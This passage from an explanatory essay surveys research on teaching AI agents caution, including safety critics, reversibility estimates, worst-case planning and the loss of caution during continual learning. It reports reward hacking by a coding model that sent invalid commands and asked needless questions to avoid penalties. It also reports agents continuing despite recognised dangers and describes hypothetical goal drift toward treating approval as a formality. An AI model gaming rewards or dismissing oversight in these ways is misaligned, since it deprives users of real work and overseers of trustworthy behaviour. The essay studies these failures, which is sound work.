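where $t$ is the time a person needs for each observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, and $N$ is the number of catastrophes the blocker needs to see. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the catastrophe, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. If the agent had been that careful from the start, collecting the same examples would have taken 110 days.

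Building a blocker therefore takes the most work when the agent is already fairly careful. Suppose one in 100,000 of the office agent's emails would leak something serious, and a reviewer needs ten seconds per email. Reviewers would have to read 12 million emails to collect 120 leaks, which would take about 16 years of full-time work. The company could write examples of leaks instead, but the blocker would then learn only about leaks that somebody had imagined.

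Recent work on robots tries to save the operator's time in another way. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), systems that learn from human takeovers generally still need a person to monitor the robot, decide when to step in and make the correction. The paper gives the last two tasks to a second agent that learns alongside the first, and keeps the person as a backup. However, two agents that learn from the same experience may well miss the same dangers.

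### Predicting failure early enough to retreat

A blocker that acts one step before a disaster is no use if the agent committed itself ten steps earlier. A *safety critic* looks further ahead. It is a neural network that estimates the probability of ending up in a forbidden state later if the agent takes a given action now. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, train theirs to satisfy

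$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) = c(s) + \bigl(1-c(s)\bigr)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[Q_{\text{risk}}(s',a')\bigr]$$

Here $c(s)$ is 1 if state $s$ is forbidden and 0 otherwise, $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action, and $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ makes failures further in the future count for less.

Suppose a ramp in the hospital ends at a flight of stairs, and $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ is 0.9. A robot that drives forward from the bottom of the ramp goes over the edge 60% of the time and otherwise stops safely, so the estimated risk at the bottom is $0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.54$. Driving forward from the top always takes the robot to the bottom, so the estimated risk at the top is $0.9 \times 0.54$, or about 0.49. If the limit is 0.3, the system intervenes at the top, even though the bottom of the ramp is not a forbidden position.

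Thananjeyan and colleagues then use two policies. The task policy is trained only to maximize reward. When the critic rates its proposed action as too risky, a *recovery policy*, trained only to reduce the estimated risk, acts instead. The method of Wendl and colleagues also hands control to a more careful policy, but that policy must be safe from the start, whereas the recovery policy is learned.

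The critic still has to be trained on some failures. The researchers supplied them by steering the agent towards the nearest obstacle under controlled conditions. In a task where a robot arm had to pull one block from among others without toppling them, they normally provided 20,000 recorded steps, but 1,000 were enough for good performance. The method did much worse without this preparation, which mattered more than learning about danger during the task.

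In six simulated tasks, the method's ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. The researchers also tested it on a surgical robot arm, which had to bring its tip within 2 millimetres of a target without touching plastic obstacles. The ratio there was about three times better, though each method had only three runs. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy had failed to prevent the violation. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging because the system could call a person when the recovery policy takes over.

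A critic can also carry caution from one task to another. In *Learning to be Safe* (2020), an agent trains a safety critic, then uses it to restrict its actions while learning new tasks. In simulation, it failed substantially less often than agents using earlier methods. But the paper leaves for future work how to handle situations unlike those the critic was trained on. A neural network returns a number for any input, so a critic trained on stairwells will still estimate the risk at a loading dock, but nothing in its training ensures that the estimate is high.

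### Learning what cannot be undone

A blocker and a critic both need examples labelled as harmful. *There Is No Turning Back* (2021) proposes a way to learn about irreversible actions without labels. A neural network is trained to predict which of two moments in a recording came first. In recordings of a ward, an open door comes before a closed one about as often as after it, so the network can do no better than chance. An intact vase always comes before the same vase in pieces. When the network predicts the order with high confidence, the change between the two moments is probably irreversible.

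The agent can use these estimates to reject any action whose reversibility falls below a threshold. In a small grid world where walking on grass spoils it, an agent trained this way spoiled no grass while learning its task, but it learned more slowly. If the designers set the threshold too high, the agent may reject so many actions that it stops learning.

The method needs recordings in which someone has already broken a vase or stepped on the grass. If a wall clock were visible in those recordings, everything would look irreversible. Like relative reachability, the method also treats all irreversible changes alike, so it can't distinguish emailing an invoice from emailing the medical records.

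*Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises two further features of the method. The network compares only moments that are close together, so it misses slower ways to undo an action. If it compares moments up to an hour apart, for example, a file restored from backup the next day looks permanently lost. The method also uses a single threshold for every kind of state and action, so designers must adjust it for each new environment. The paper's own agent keeps a running estimate of how reversible its actions have been and rolls back bad moves. Designers can change the estimate's horizon without retraining the agent.

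In *When to Ask for Help* (2022), the agent uses a reversibility classifier to check whether it is already in a state it can't leave. This works for a robot trapped in a basement, because someone can let it out, but it doesn't help a patient whose treatment the robot has delayed. It is also hard to tell how much of an agent's trouble comes from irreversibility and how much from the task's difficulty. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) pairs each irreversible task with an otherwise identical reversible one so that researchers can measure the difference.

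### Familiar dangers in new places

All these methods can teach an agent to avoid dangers much like the ones in its training data, but early evidence is mixed on whether that caution carries over, even when the changes are small. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) trained agents on a limited number of layouts and tested them on new ones, with one attempt each.

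The first environment was a five-by-five grid with one goal square and one lava square. Only the layout changed between grids. The standard agent performed perfectly on the grids it had trained on but walked into lava on new ones, even after training on 1,000 grids.

Two changes made the agent safer. One averaged the estimates of nine separately trained networks, so that the other eight could outweigh one network's mistake. The other added a blocker, which learned from the catastrophes recorded in training and made the agent try its next-best action when its first choice looked dangerous. Both greatly reduced the number of catastrophes, even with very few training grids. However, with more than 100 training grids, the agent with the blocker solved fewer new grids than the standard agent, possibly because the blocker stopped too many safe moves.

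The second environment was a simplified version of CoinRun, a video game in which the agent jumps over lava to reach a coin. Kenton and colleagues trained five agents on each of several sets of 10 to 200 levels. Combining the five did not make them significantly safer than a single agent. The researchers suspect that the results differed from those in the grid because of timing. In the grid, the agent reaches the lava one step after the wrong move, but in CoinRun it lands in the lava several steps after a bad jump and cannot change course in the air.

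They then tested whether the agent could at least predict that it was about to fail and call for help. Its warning score was

$$U = \alpha\mu + \beta\sigma$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the five networks' estimates of future reward, $\sigma$ is how far the estimates spread, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weight of each. For agents trained on ten levels, including the spread improved predictions of a catastrophe on the next step. It helped less when the agent had to predict ten steps ahead or had trained on more levels. Disagreement between networks thus carries some information about danger, but in this game it is most useful when the agent is already in the air.

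The lava in these tests looked and behaved the same everywhere. A hospital robot that knows stairs are dangerous faces a harder problem when it first encounters a cable, because the danger itself is new.

*Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020) studies an agent that practises in a variety of environments, where it learns to estimate risk, and then keeps learning in a new one. The agent is designed to act more cautiously in the new environment than it did during practice. It does so from its first action, so it does not need to have an accident there to become careful. It failed less often in the new environment than the agents it was compared with.

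### Planning for the worst plausible reward

*Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) is the most direct attempt to teach caution about new things. It gives the example of a self-driving car that encounters snow for the first time. A person would slow down, but an ordinary learning program estimates the reward of each action from the past situations that look most similar, then picks the action with the highest estimate.

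The method first trains many neural networks to predict reward from the same experience, each with different random starting weights and a different ordering of the examples. Their predictions agree in familiar situations, where the data constrain them, but may differ in unfamiliar ones, since many reward functions fit the same data. The algorithm repeatedly draws $N$ of these networks, finds the $k$ under which the current policy does worst, and improves the policy's predicted reward under those $k$. Setting $k$ equal to $N$ optimizes average performance across the networks, while setting $k$ to 1 with a large $N$ optimizes for something close to the worst case.

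Suppose a supplier asks the office agent for information about a project. The agent has sent short summaries hundreds of times, and five networks all predict a reward of 3 for sending another. The agent has never shared a whole project folder. Four networks predict rewards of 8, 7, 6 and 5 for sharing it, treating the folder as a more generous summary. The fifth predicts −10, perhaps because the agent was once penalised for sending a long attachment.

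| Predictions that count | Sharing the folder | Sending a summary | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 3.2 | 3 | Share the folder |
| The worst three | 0.3 | 3 | Send a summary |
| The worst one | −10 | 3 | Send a summary |

The agent prefers the summary because the networks agree about it, not because anyone has told it which option is safe. But if the fifth network had predicted 4, the worst case for the folder would have been 4, and even the most cautious agent would have shared the folder. The method protects against a danger only if some of the networks predict it.

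In the first experiment, the agent earned 1 for correctly naming a handwritten digit in a picture and 0 for a mistake. An eleventh action, which the researchers thought of as asking for help, always earned 0.25. They then showed the agent pictures of letters and clothing, which it had never seen. The table compares an ordinary agent with the most cautious one, which planned for the worst of 20 networks.

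| Pictures | Ordinary agent asks for help | Most cautious agent asks for help |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | Almost never | 2% |
| Letters | About 1% | 68% |
| Clothing | About 2% | 89% |

Caution barely reduced accuracy on familiar pictures, where all the agents named at least 96% of the digits correctly. But these results come from working out a separate policy for each picture. When the algorithm worked out a single policy for the whole collection, the most cautious agent asked for help on only 29% of the clothing and 6% of the letters. A network that is the worst on average over thousands of pictures may still be optimistic about many of them. To achieve the higher figures, a deployed agent would have to repeat the calculation for every unfamiliar situation.

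In a second experiment, the agent had no action for asking for help. Answering with the digit $a$ earned $a+1$ if correct and lost $(a+2)/9$ if wrong. Saying "nine" could earn 10 or lose 1.22, while saying "zero" could earn 1 or lose 0.22. For a picture that is equally likely to be any digit, every answer has the same expected reward of −0.1, so choosing a lower number reduces the possible gain and loss without changing the average. On pictures of clothing, the more cautious agents chose lower numbers. In a third version, help was available only when the picture contained a signal. The cautious agents often asked for help when they saw the signal and never when it was missing.

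The last experiment comes closest to testing a new danger. An agent drove along a two-lane road with a ditch on each side, earning 1 for every space it moved forward and losing twice its speed when it hit an obstacle. In training, obstacles appeared only in the ditches, but in the test they also appeared on the road. Ordinary agents almost always drove at full speed, because everything they had learned about the road favoured speed. The cautious agents slowed down, hit fewer obstacles and hit them at lower speeds. Some of the networks had generalised from obstacles in the ditch to obstacles on the road, and planning for the worst case gave those networks more influence.

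### How far the result reaches

These are still early results in very small worlds. The algorithm needs a table of every state and must evaluate each policy exactly, which rules out most real tasks. It also assumes that the agent knows what its actions will do and is unsure only how good the results will be. That assumption is restrictive. In Mohammedalamen and colleagues' own example of snow, much of the danger is that the brakes no longer do what the driver expects.

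An agent also needs enough ordinary experience to become cautious. When the researchers added noise to the rewards and trained the networks on only 1% of the digits, planning for the worst case no longer made the agent ask for help. The networks had not seen enough to learn that the reward for help was steady. With 10% of the digits, planning for the worst case made the agent ask for help again, and the effect was stronger than with all the digits. An agent that has just started work may therefore not act cautiously, because it does not yet know which option is reliable.

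A follow-up, *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025), applies the method to agents that don't always observe their reward. Such an agent may enter a new kind of state and never find out whether it acted well there. The office agent is often in this position, because it may never learn what a supplier did with a file. Behdin and colleagues cite the original work in reply to people who consider frozen policies safer, as evidence that training can make agents cautious about things they have never observed. The original work shows that this is possible, but experiments with digits and a toy road provide little evidence about hospitals.

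*Meta-learning* could teach caution more directly. It trains a network on many tasks so that the network learns to adapt quickly to a new one. In *in-context reinforcement learning*, the network's weights stay fixed during the new task, and it adapts using only the record of its actions and rewards. If developers score the network from its first action in each training task, it loses reward for every harmful experiment and may learn to experiment cautiously.

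Suppose a robot practises in thousands of simulated rooms with unfamiliar objects. It gains 5 points for pushing a sturdy object aside and loses 100 for pushing a fragile one. It can also tap an object lightly, which loses it 1 point but reveals whether the object is fragile. If 10% of objects are fragile, pushing without tapping scores an average of $0.9 \times 5 - 0.1 \times 100 = -5.5$ points per object. Tapping first and pushing only the sturdy ones scores $0.9 \times 5 - 1 = 3.5$. The robot should learn to tap whatever it does not recognise, including objects that weren't in any practice room.

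If only one object in 1,000 is fragile, pushing earns about 4.9 and tapping first about 4.0, so the same training teaches the robot to push without tapping. With these rewards, tapping first earns more only when more than 1% of objects are fragile. To teach caution about rare disasters, developers would have to make disasters more common in training than in reality, or make the penalties larger. They would also need practice rooms where a gentle test reveals the danger, though some real actions, such as sending an email, can't be tested gently first.

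### Has a language model already had the experience?

A language model may need less of this practice because its training text describes other people's accidents. Saunders and colleagues point out that chemists know to avoid certain chemicals even if no human has ever been exposed to them. They suggest that an agent with a good model of the world could similarly work out that an action is catastrophic without trying it. An office agent built on a language model may never have leaked a medical record, but it has been trained on many accounts of data breaches and why they matter.

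Pretraining gives models fairly broad knowledge of dangers. Even without a constitution, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people about most of the instructions in the ASIMOV benchmark. Many dangers that would be new to an ordinary reinforcement learner are therefore familiar to a pretrained model. But the model can't learn local facts from pretraining, such as that the backups stopped a month ago or that a supplier also works for a competitor.

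An agent can also recognize a danger and continue anyway. The workplace agent that sent internal risk flags to a customer had already identified the problem, and so had Claude Opus 4.7 when it carried on against a target it knew was real. Neither case is a controlled test of caution, but it isn't clear that more experience of danger would have helped. Training would have to make agents more likely to stop when they notice a reason to.

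The agents in the digit experiment could only choose an action that stood for help. A language model can do better by asking a specific question, such as whether the supplier is allowed to see the second sheet of a workbook, which a person can answer in seconds. Google's ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark tests for this kind of behaviour in robots.

A language model's uncertainty is harder to measure reliably. The company could ask the model the same question 20 times and see how much the answers vary. But all 20 answers would come from the same weights, so they could agree and still be wrong. Using several models would help if they made different mistakes, though models trained on much the same text may misjudge the same unusual email.

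### What caution costs

The figures from the digit experiment give a rough idea of how many questions staff might have to answer. Suppose the office agent handles 10,000 tasks, of which 100 are unfamiliar, and asks for help as often as the most cautious agent did with clothing and digits. It would ask for help with 89 of the unfamiliar tasks and 198 of the familiar ones, and do the other 11 unfamiliar tasks on its own. If one unfamiliar task in ten is dangerous, staff would answer 287 questions to prevent about nine accidents, or about 32 questions for each accident prevented.

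That trade-off would be worthwhile if the accidents were leaks of medical records and somebody had time to answer the agent's questions. Otherwise, the agent would have to leave all 287 tasks undone, including 198 routine ones. Developers can reduce the number of questions by making the agent less cautious, but it will then miss more of the unfamiliar tasks. Kenton and colleagues reported both the share of levels solved and the share that ended in catastrophe, because counting only completed tasks favours a less cautious agent and counting only accidents favours one that does nothing. They treated running out of time as an acceptable failure.

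These calculations assume that the agent can tell which tasks are unfamiliar. Critics of learned caution object that an agent has to recognise a situation as new before it can be careful about it. Mohammedalamen and colleagues' method partly addresses this objection, because the agent becomes more careful whenever its networks disagree, without a separate detector for new situations.

The objection still holds when a new danger closely resembles something familiar. The cautious agent in the digit experiment failed to ask for help mainly with letters such as o, s, l and z, which look like 0, 5, 1 and 2. A person might reasonably have made the same mistake. But a workbook of orders with one added sheet of medical records similarly resembles an ordinary workbook of orders, and the 11 unfamiliar tasks that the agent handles alone would probably include many such cases. A hospital robot has a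 better chance of noticing that a machine in a corridor is unfamiliar.

Too much caution can also stop the agent from learning. If it never shares a folder, it can't discover that most folders are harmless, so its networks' predictions continue to differ and it continues to refuse. Someone else has to supply the missing experience. If colleagues share several harmless folders and each earns a reward of about 6, networks retrained on those examples might predict between 5 and 7. The lowest prediction would then exceed the 3 for a summary, and the agent would begin to share folders itself. But because the new examples were all harmless, the networks might all predict a similarly high reward for sharing a folder that contains medical records.

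Saunders and colleagues suggest setting the blocker to stop anything remotely suspicious at first, then relaxing it until the agent can learn the task. This is sensible in a video game, but in a hospital the danger to patients would depend on how much freedom the robot needs in order to learn, and that may be more danger than the hospital should accept.

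## Does learned caution last while the agent keeps learning?

An agent that has learned to hesitate over an unfamiliar folder may lose that habit if it keeps learning after release. Each update changes the same network that produces its caution, and the agent may learn from later experience to hesitate less. Cursor's and Lyft's systems are practical examples of learning after release.

### Two systems that learn in service

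Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. It handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing the suggestion earns on average

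$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model does best to stay silent whenever $p$ is below 25%. This is a mild form of learned caution, and it seems to have worked. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

The learning method needs data from the current policy, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before it can compute the next one. Each cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours. A bad version would handle about 33 million requests in two hours, but most of its mistakes would distract a programmer only for a moment. A plausible suggestion with a bug in it is more harmful, because the programmer accepts it and the simplified reward counts it as a success.

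Cursor has since extended the approach to Composer, a model that edits files and runs commands for the user. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the weights and tests the new version before releasing it. In a comparison on live users, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the codebase, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

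Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. Cursor at first discarded any example in which the model sent an invalid command to a tool, so Composer learned to send invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a question, because the reward never penalised it for code it hadn't written. A cautious agent should ask when a request is unclear, but this reward did nothing to discourage asking too often. The rate of edits would have dropped steeply if Cursor's monitoring hadn't caught the problem. Cursor corrected the reward in both cases.

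Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in live use, because people who want working code will complain, whereas a model that cheats in simulation scores higher. Cursor did run into unexpected reward hacking when it trained a later model, Composer 2.5, on large numbers of synthetic tasks. But the argument covers only faults that users notice and mind. A supplier who received the staff's medical records from the office agent might be satisfied with the reply and not complain.

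The other system matches Lyft's drivers to riders every few seconds. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, explain that it estimates $V(s)$, the money that a driver at a given place and time $s$ can expect to earn over the next few hours. After a match, it adjusts the estimate:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\bigl(r + \gamma^{d}\,V(s') - V(s)\bigr)$$

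Here $r$ is the fare, $d$ is the length of the trip, $s'$ is where and when it ends, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose the estimate for Oakland at 7 a.m. is $225, and a $45 trip takes the driver to San Francisco, where the estimate is $200. If we ignore the discount, the trip was worth $20 more than expected. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, the estimate for Oakland rises to $227.

When Lyft matches a rider and a driver badly, the rider waits or gets no car, and the driver has a long trip to the pickup. Lyft can usually make up for this, but not always if the rider has missed a medical appointment. An early version of its matching program did not account for some complexities of the market and recommended a fair number of poor matches.

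Lyft tested the program by switching it on and off across whole regions for a month. It couldn't test the program on half its users, because both halves share the same drivers and the program would have moved those drivers around for everybody. The market took two to three hours to settle after each switch-on, so each period had to last more than four hours. While the program was on, requests for which Lyft could find no driver fell by 13% and riders' cancellations fell by 3%. Lyft estimated the extra revenue at over $30 million a year.

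Because the estimates change constantly, this experiment tested the *learning rule* under that month's conditions and could not certify any particular policy. Such a test makes sense when mistakes are small and frequent, because a month contains enough of them to measure, but it would reveal very little about a mistake that happens once in ten years. Lyft also chose simple estimates over a deep neural network, which Azagirre and colleagues considered too opaque for such a critical part of the business.

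### Should the agent be frozen instead?

Behdin and colleagues use both systems as evidence against freezing deployed agents, because a frozen policy can't adapt to four kinds of change. Two of them occur at Lyft. Each match moves a driver, which affects which matches are possible next, and the market also changes by itself. On New Year's Eve in Miami, for example, demand rose and drivers became scarce. Lyft's estimates climbed above the previous week's, then came back down within days. The other two kinds are changes of goal, as when a regulator issues a new safety rule, and new situations, including rare disasters that an agent may treat as impossible.

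In a simulated test, a frozen policy controlling a pendulum failed as friction built up in the joint, while a policy that kept learning maintained its performance. Behdin and colleagues conclude that freezing a policy isn't safer than letting it keep learning, since a frozen policy either gets worse or needs people to retrain it, and both carry risks.

Novelty is a convincing reason to keep learning when changes are gradual and mistakes do little harm. It is a weaker reason when a new danger could cause irreversible harm, because the agent learns about the danger only after the harm is done.

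The main argument for freezing is that the policy in use is still the one people tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that current safety evaluations depend on this. If a government institute spent two weeks testing Composer while Cursor released a new version every five hours, the institute's findings would describe a version 67 releases out of date.

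The office agent's notes can change its behaviour even when its weights are frozen, but notes are easier to repair than weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative observes that people can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a network's weights.

Developers can also compromise by freezing the agent, retraining it periodically and testing each new version. Behdin and colleagues accept that this can count as continual learning, but object that people, with their limited knowledge, decide when and how the agent changes. For an agent whose mistakes are irreversible, that human control is the main advantage. Composer already works somewhat like this, though each version may last only five hours.

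### Why caution is easy to overwrite

Neural networks tend to lose old skills when they learn new ones, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. Suppose one weight in the hospital robot's network controls how hard it brakes for anything in its path, whether a person or a parked trolley. The robot learns to brake hard on day shifts, then moves to night shifts, where it meets only parked trolleys. Braking hard for them wastes time, so each update lowers the weight a little. When the robot goes back to day shifts, it brakes too late for people, because the night data included no people and so gave the network no reason to keep the weight high.

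This can happen to any skill, but caution has less to sustain it than most. The robot steers on every trip, so its updates keep correcting errors in its steering. Careful braking slows every trip and helps only on the rare occasion when it prevents a collision. If the robot's caution works, its recent experience also no longer includes the collisions from which it learned to be careful. The Lagrange multiplier in the earlier shortcut example had the same weakness, since it fell during every period without collisions until the shortcut was worth taking again.

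*Elastic weight consolidation* (EWC) is a common remedy. It adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered in an earlier task:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2}\,F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{*})^2$$

The first term measures error on the new task. The value of weight $i$ after the old task is $\theta_i^{*}$, and $F_i$ is the weight's importance, estimated from how strongly it affected the agent's choices on that task. If $\lambda$ is 2, moving a weight of importance 10 by 0.5 adds 2.5 to the penalty, while moving a weight of importance 0.1 by the same amount adds 0.025. Training on the new task therefore tends to change the weights that mattered little for the old one.

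### Three tests of safety under change

In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tested whether existing methods can keep a robot both safe and skilled while its circumstances change. They used two simulated robots, each with a fixed speed limit. HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, earns reward for speed, but each step above 3.21 metres per second counts as one safety violation. After each million steps, the researchers removed a leg or restored a missing one. The other robot, a four-legged "ant" with a limit of 2.62 metres per second, lost either its front or its back pair of legs.

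The third robot was an arm that had to close a tap, press a button and shut a drawer, then repeat the sequence. It had two million steps for each task. A coffee mug stood between the arm and its goal, and the cost at each step was the mug's tilt in degrees.

The researchers compared eight algorithms. PPO, a standard method, has no protection against harm or forgetting. Three others are designed for safety: CPO, a Lagrangian version of PPO, and CPPO-PID, which sets the Lagrange multiplier with a feedback controller. Two are designed only to prevent forgetting: PPO with EWC, and experience replay, which mixes old experience into new updates.

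Coursey and colleagues designed the remaining two to do both jobs. Safe EWC combines PPO and EWC, and subtracts five times the cost from the reward. Cost-Fisher EWC doesn't change the reward, but gives less protection to weights that mattered in costly situations, so the robot can lose unsafe habits more easily.

The table shows the HalfCheetah results, averaged over five runs. "Forgetting" is the reward the robot had lost when it returned to a task, as a share of the range between its first and final scores.

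| Algorithm | Final reward | Forgetting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 1,554 | 0.284 | 831 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 0.242 | 577 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 |
| Experience replay | 505 | 0.173 | 667 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 |
| Cost-Fisher EWC | 2,067 | 0.221 | 6,294 |

The three safety methods cut safety cost by about 90%, but CPO lost more than half of its gains between visits to a task. EWC alone hardly improved safety. Experience replay forgot the least, mostly because it had learned little. Safe EWC did best overall, with the lowest cost and little forgetting.

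Costs for the ant followed a similar pattern, from 312 for Safe EWC to about 11,200 for Cost-Fisher EWC. Most methods were still improving near the end of training, so forgetting was low for all of them except CPO. We can therefore learn little about retention from this test, which was much easier than the arm.

| Algorithm | Tasks completed | Forgetting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 89% | 0.440 | 112,210 |
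| CPO | 85% | 0.560 | 68,818 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 12% | 0.025 | 55,758 |
| CPPO-PID | 1% | −0.618 | 18,057 |
| PPO with EWC | 88% | 0.366 | 130,253 |
| Safe EWC | 14% | 0.070 | 25,014 |
| Cost-Fisher EWC | 79% | 0.510 | 126,259 |

No method was both safe and useful. The robot arms with low forgetting scores had learned almost nothing they could forget. Safe EWC may have done poorly because of its penalty. Each step with a mug on its side adds 90 to the cost, which takes 450 points off the reward, and an arm can avoid this by hardly moving. For most methods, the standard deviation of the cost across runs and tasks was larger than the average, so small differences in the last column mean little.

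The forgetting scores measure reward or completed tasks, so they can't show whether a robot forgot to be safe. The safety-violation curves are better evidence. When CPO's task changed from the tap to the button, violations jumped, although the mug was as fragile as before. They jumped again when it returned to the button, which it had already practised for two million steps. Coursey and colleagues take this as a sign that CPO forgets its safety constraints when the reward changes. Safe EWC showed no such jump on the arm, but it completed only 14% of its tasks, so it had fewer chances to knock over the mug.

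In a further test on HalfCheetah, the researchers moved Safe EWC's cost penalty from the reward to the loss function, and the cost rose from 393 to 6,423. They suggest that the penalty was too weak there, but the results match those of PPO with EWC to the last digit, so the penalty appears to have had no effect on learning. Without measuring violations, developers could miss that a safety term in their code does nothing.

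These experiments made the problem easier in some ways. The robots knew when their task had changed, which a hospital robot usually wouldn't, and the limits applied to average cost, so the robots could violate them and carry on. Changes in a real building may also be more gradual. Coursey and colleagues expect gradual change to be easier to adapt to but harder to detect.

Some evidence comes from real robots. Safe Continual Domain Adaptation, a method published by Josifovski and colleagues in 2025, trains a policy in varied simulated conditions and then lets it adapt on the robot under a cost limit, with a penalty for changing important weights. The penalty protects only the policy, and the robot's estimates of reward and cost keep changing. According to Zhou and colleagues, the robots adapted with less forgetting and kept average costs under control in the conditions tested. These results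 are more encouraging than those from the simulated arm, but they also concern average costs.

For language models, the most direct evidence comes from *fine-tuning*, in which developers train a finished model further on new data. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan considers catastrophic forgetting less of a problem than it used to be, because large models have more capacity and developers can mix in old data or train only a small set of added weights. But she also cites a finding that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can weaken a model's safety training. In another of her examples, training on a small collection of web text turned the chat model GPT-OSS-20b back into something like a plain text predictor.

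Both examples involve a single round of training, not an agent that improves itself for months. They show how easily further training can damage a model's caution, but not how quickly an office agent would lose its caution by learning from ordinary work.

### Goals may change too

If the office agent forgot its caution, it would keep its old aims but pursue them less carefully. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay on language-model agents, argues that learning after release could also change an agent's aims, and describes three ways this might happen.

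Before release, developers can choose training examples that encourage good behaviour. After release, the examples come from the agent's work, and some jobs reward bad habits. The essay compares this to people who bill by the hour and become less honest about their time. It also cites a 2026 experiment in which researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI writing. Similarly, an office agent rewarded for fast replies might learn to see asking for approval as an obstacle.

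The agent may also change its goals by thinking about them. Suppose the company wants quick answers and careful handling of personal data, and the two conflict several times a week. The agent might try to make sense of the corrections it has received and write in its notes, "Speed comes first, and approval is a formality." It would read that conclusion the next day. If fifty copies of the agent share notes, one copy's conclusion can spread to the other forty-nine.

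Most of this is conjecture. The essay acknowledges that several researchers disagree about whether reflection would change an agent's goals, and expresses hope that better character training will make a model resistant to such change. All three dangers are worse when people can't read what the agent has learned, or when nothing limits how much it can change from the version they tested. A reviewer can at least easily spot a written note such as "approval is a formality".

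The essay also argues that safety training loses its *last-mover advantage*. At present, developers can correct a model's behaviour near the end of training, and nothing changes the weights after release. If the agent keeps learning, its daily work goes on changing the weights after safety training ends. The agent may also pick up dangerous knowledge that developers filtered out of its training data, perhaps from a malicious user who supplies it one harmless-looking piece at a time.

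Ordinary users could have a similar effect without meaning to. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a hypothetical coding assistant that refuses a request until the user explains that it is for a legitimate security test. If 980 of every 1,000 people who push back are honest and 20 are lying, giving in satisfies all 1,000. A reward based on satisfaction therefore favours giving in every time and counts the 20 liars as successes. Any reward that leaves out the harm done by the liars would create the same incentive.

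### Testing an agent that changes

The tests could be repeated as the agent learns, but Chan notes that current evaluations are too expensive to run continually, and that a model could adapt to tests it sees repeatedly, especially if it learns from the results. The office agent might learn to be careful only with the twenty fake medical records in the test set. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the evidence used to judge an agent separate from the feedback it learns from. They also recommend testing each version in both old and new conditions, and counting the harm done during failed trials and recovery as well as the harm done by the finished policy.

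Some checks might need little enough computing power to run all the time. Chan suggests classifiers that monitor a model's internal activity, and tests of whether its behaviour stays the same when only irrelevant details change. For example, if the agent withholds a workbook that contains medical records, it should still do so when the supplier has a different name. She adds that researchers have not yet applied these methods to continual learning, and that the methods probably won't be enough by themselves.

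The company could also require a new evaluation whenever the agent differs too much from the tested version, but that limit is hard to set. An agent that behaves differently on one email in 10,000 is very close to the tested version on average, yet that email may be the leak.

Even an agent that passes every test accumulates risk. Let $V_k$ be a violation in the period after update $k$, and suppose the evidence limits its probability to $\delta_k$. Zhou and colleagues point out that the chance of at least one violation over $K$ updates then satisfies

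$$\Pr\Bigl(\bigcup_{k=1}^{K} V_k\Bigr) \le \sum_{k=1}^{K} \delta_k$$

If each $\delta_k$ is 1 in 10,000, the bound for a year of nightly updates is 3.65%. Updating every five hours raises it to about 17.5%. To keep the yearly bound at 1%, the company would have to show that each of those 1,752 updates carries a risk below about 1 in 175,000, with only five hours of new data each time.

### Protecting caution, or stopping

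Another remedy is to prevent updates from changing the parts of the agent that keep it safe. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests separating "stable" components, which hold the safety behaviour, from "plastic" ones, which learn. Present networks have no such division. EWC approximates one, but it has to estimate which weights matter from a sample of past behaviour. Coursey and colleagues used the last episode of each task as the sample. If nobody stepped in front of the robot during that episode, EWC may treat the weights that make it brake for people as unimportant and leave them free to change. Developers would have to deliberately include dangerous situations in the sample.

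A separate shield or blocker avoids this problem because the agent's updates don't change it. However, some monitors use the agent's internal features as input, and an update can change what those features mean. An agent that has found new things to do may also reach situations the monitor has never encountered.

Developers can also repeat the safety training. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes a hypothetical protocol in which the model gets a little character training each day before it goes back to work. That would restore some of the last-mover advantage, one day at a time. It might also let developers correct a newly discovered fault faster than they can now.

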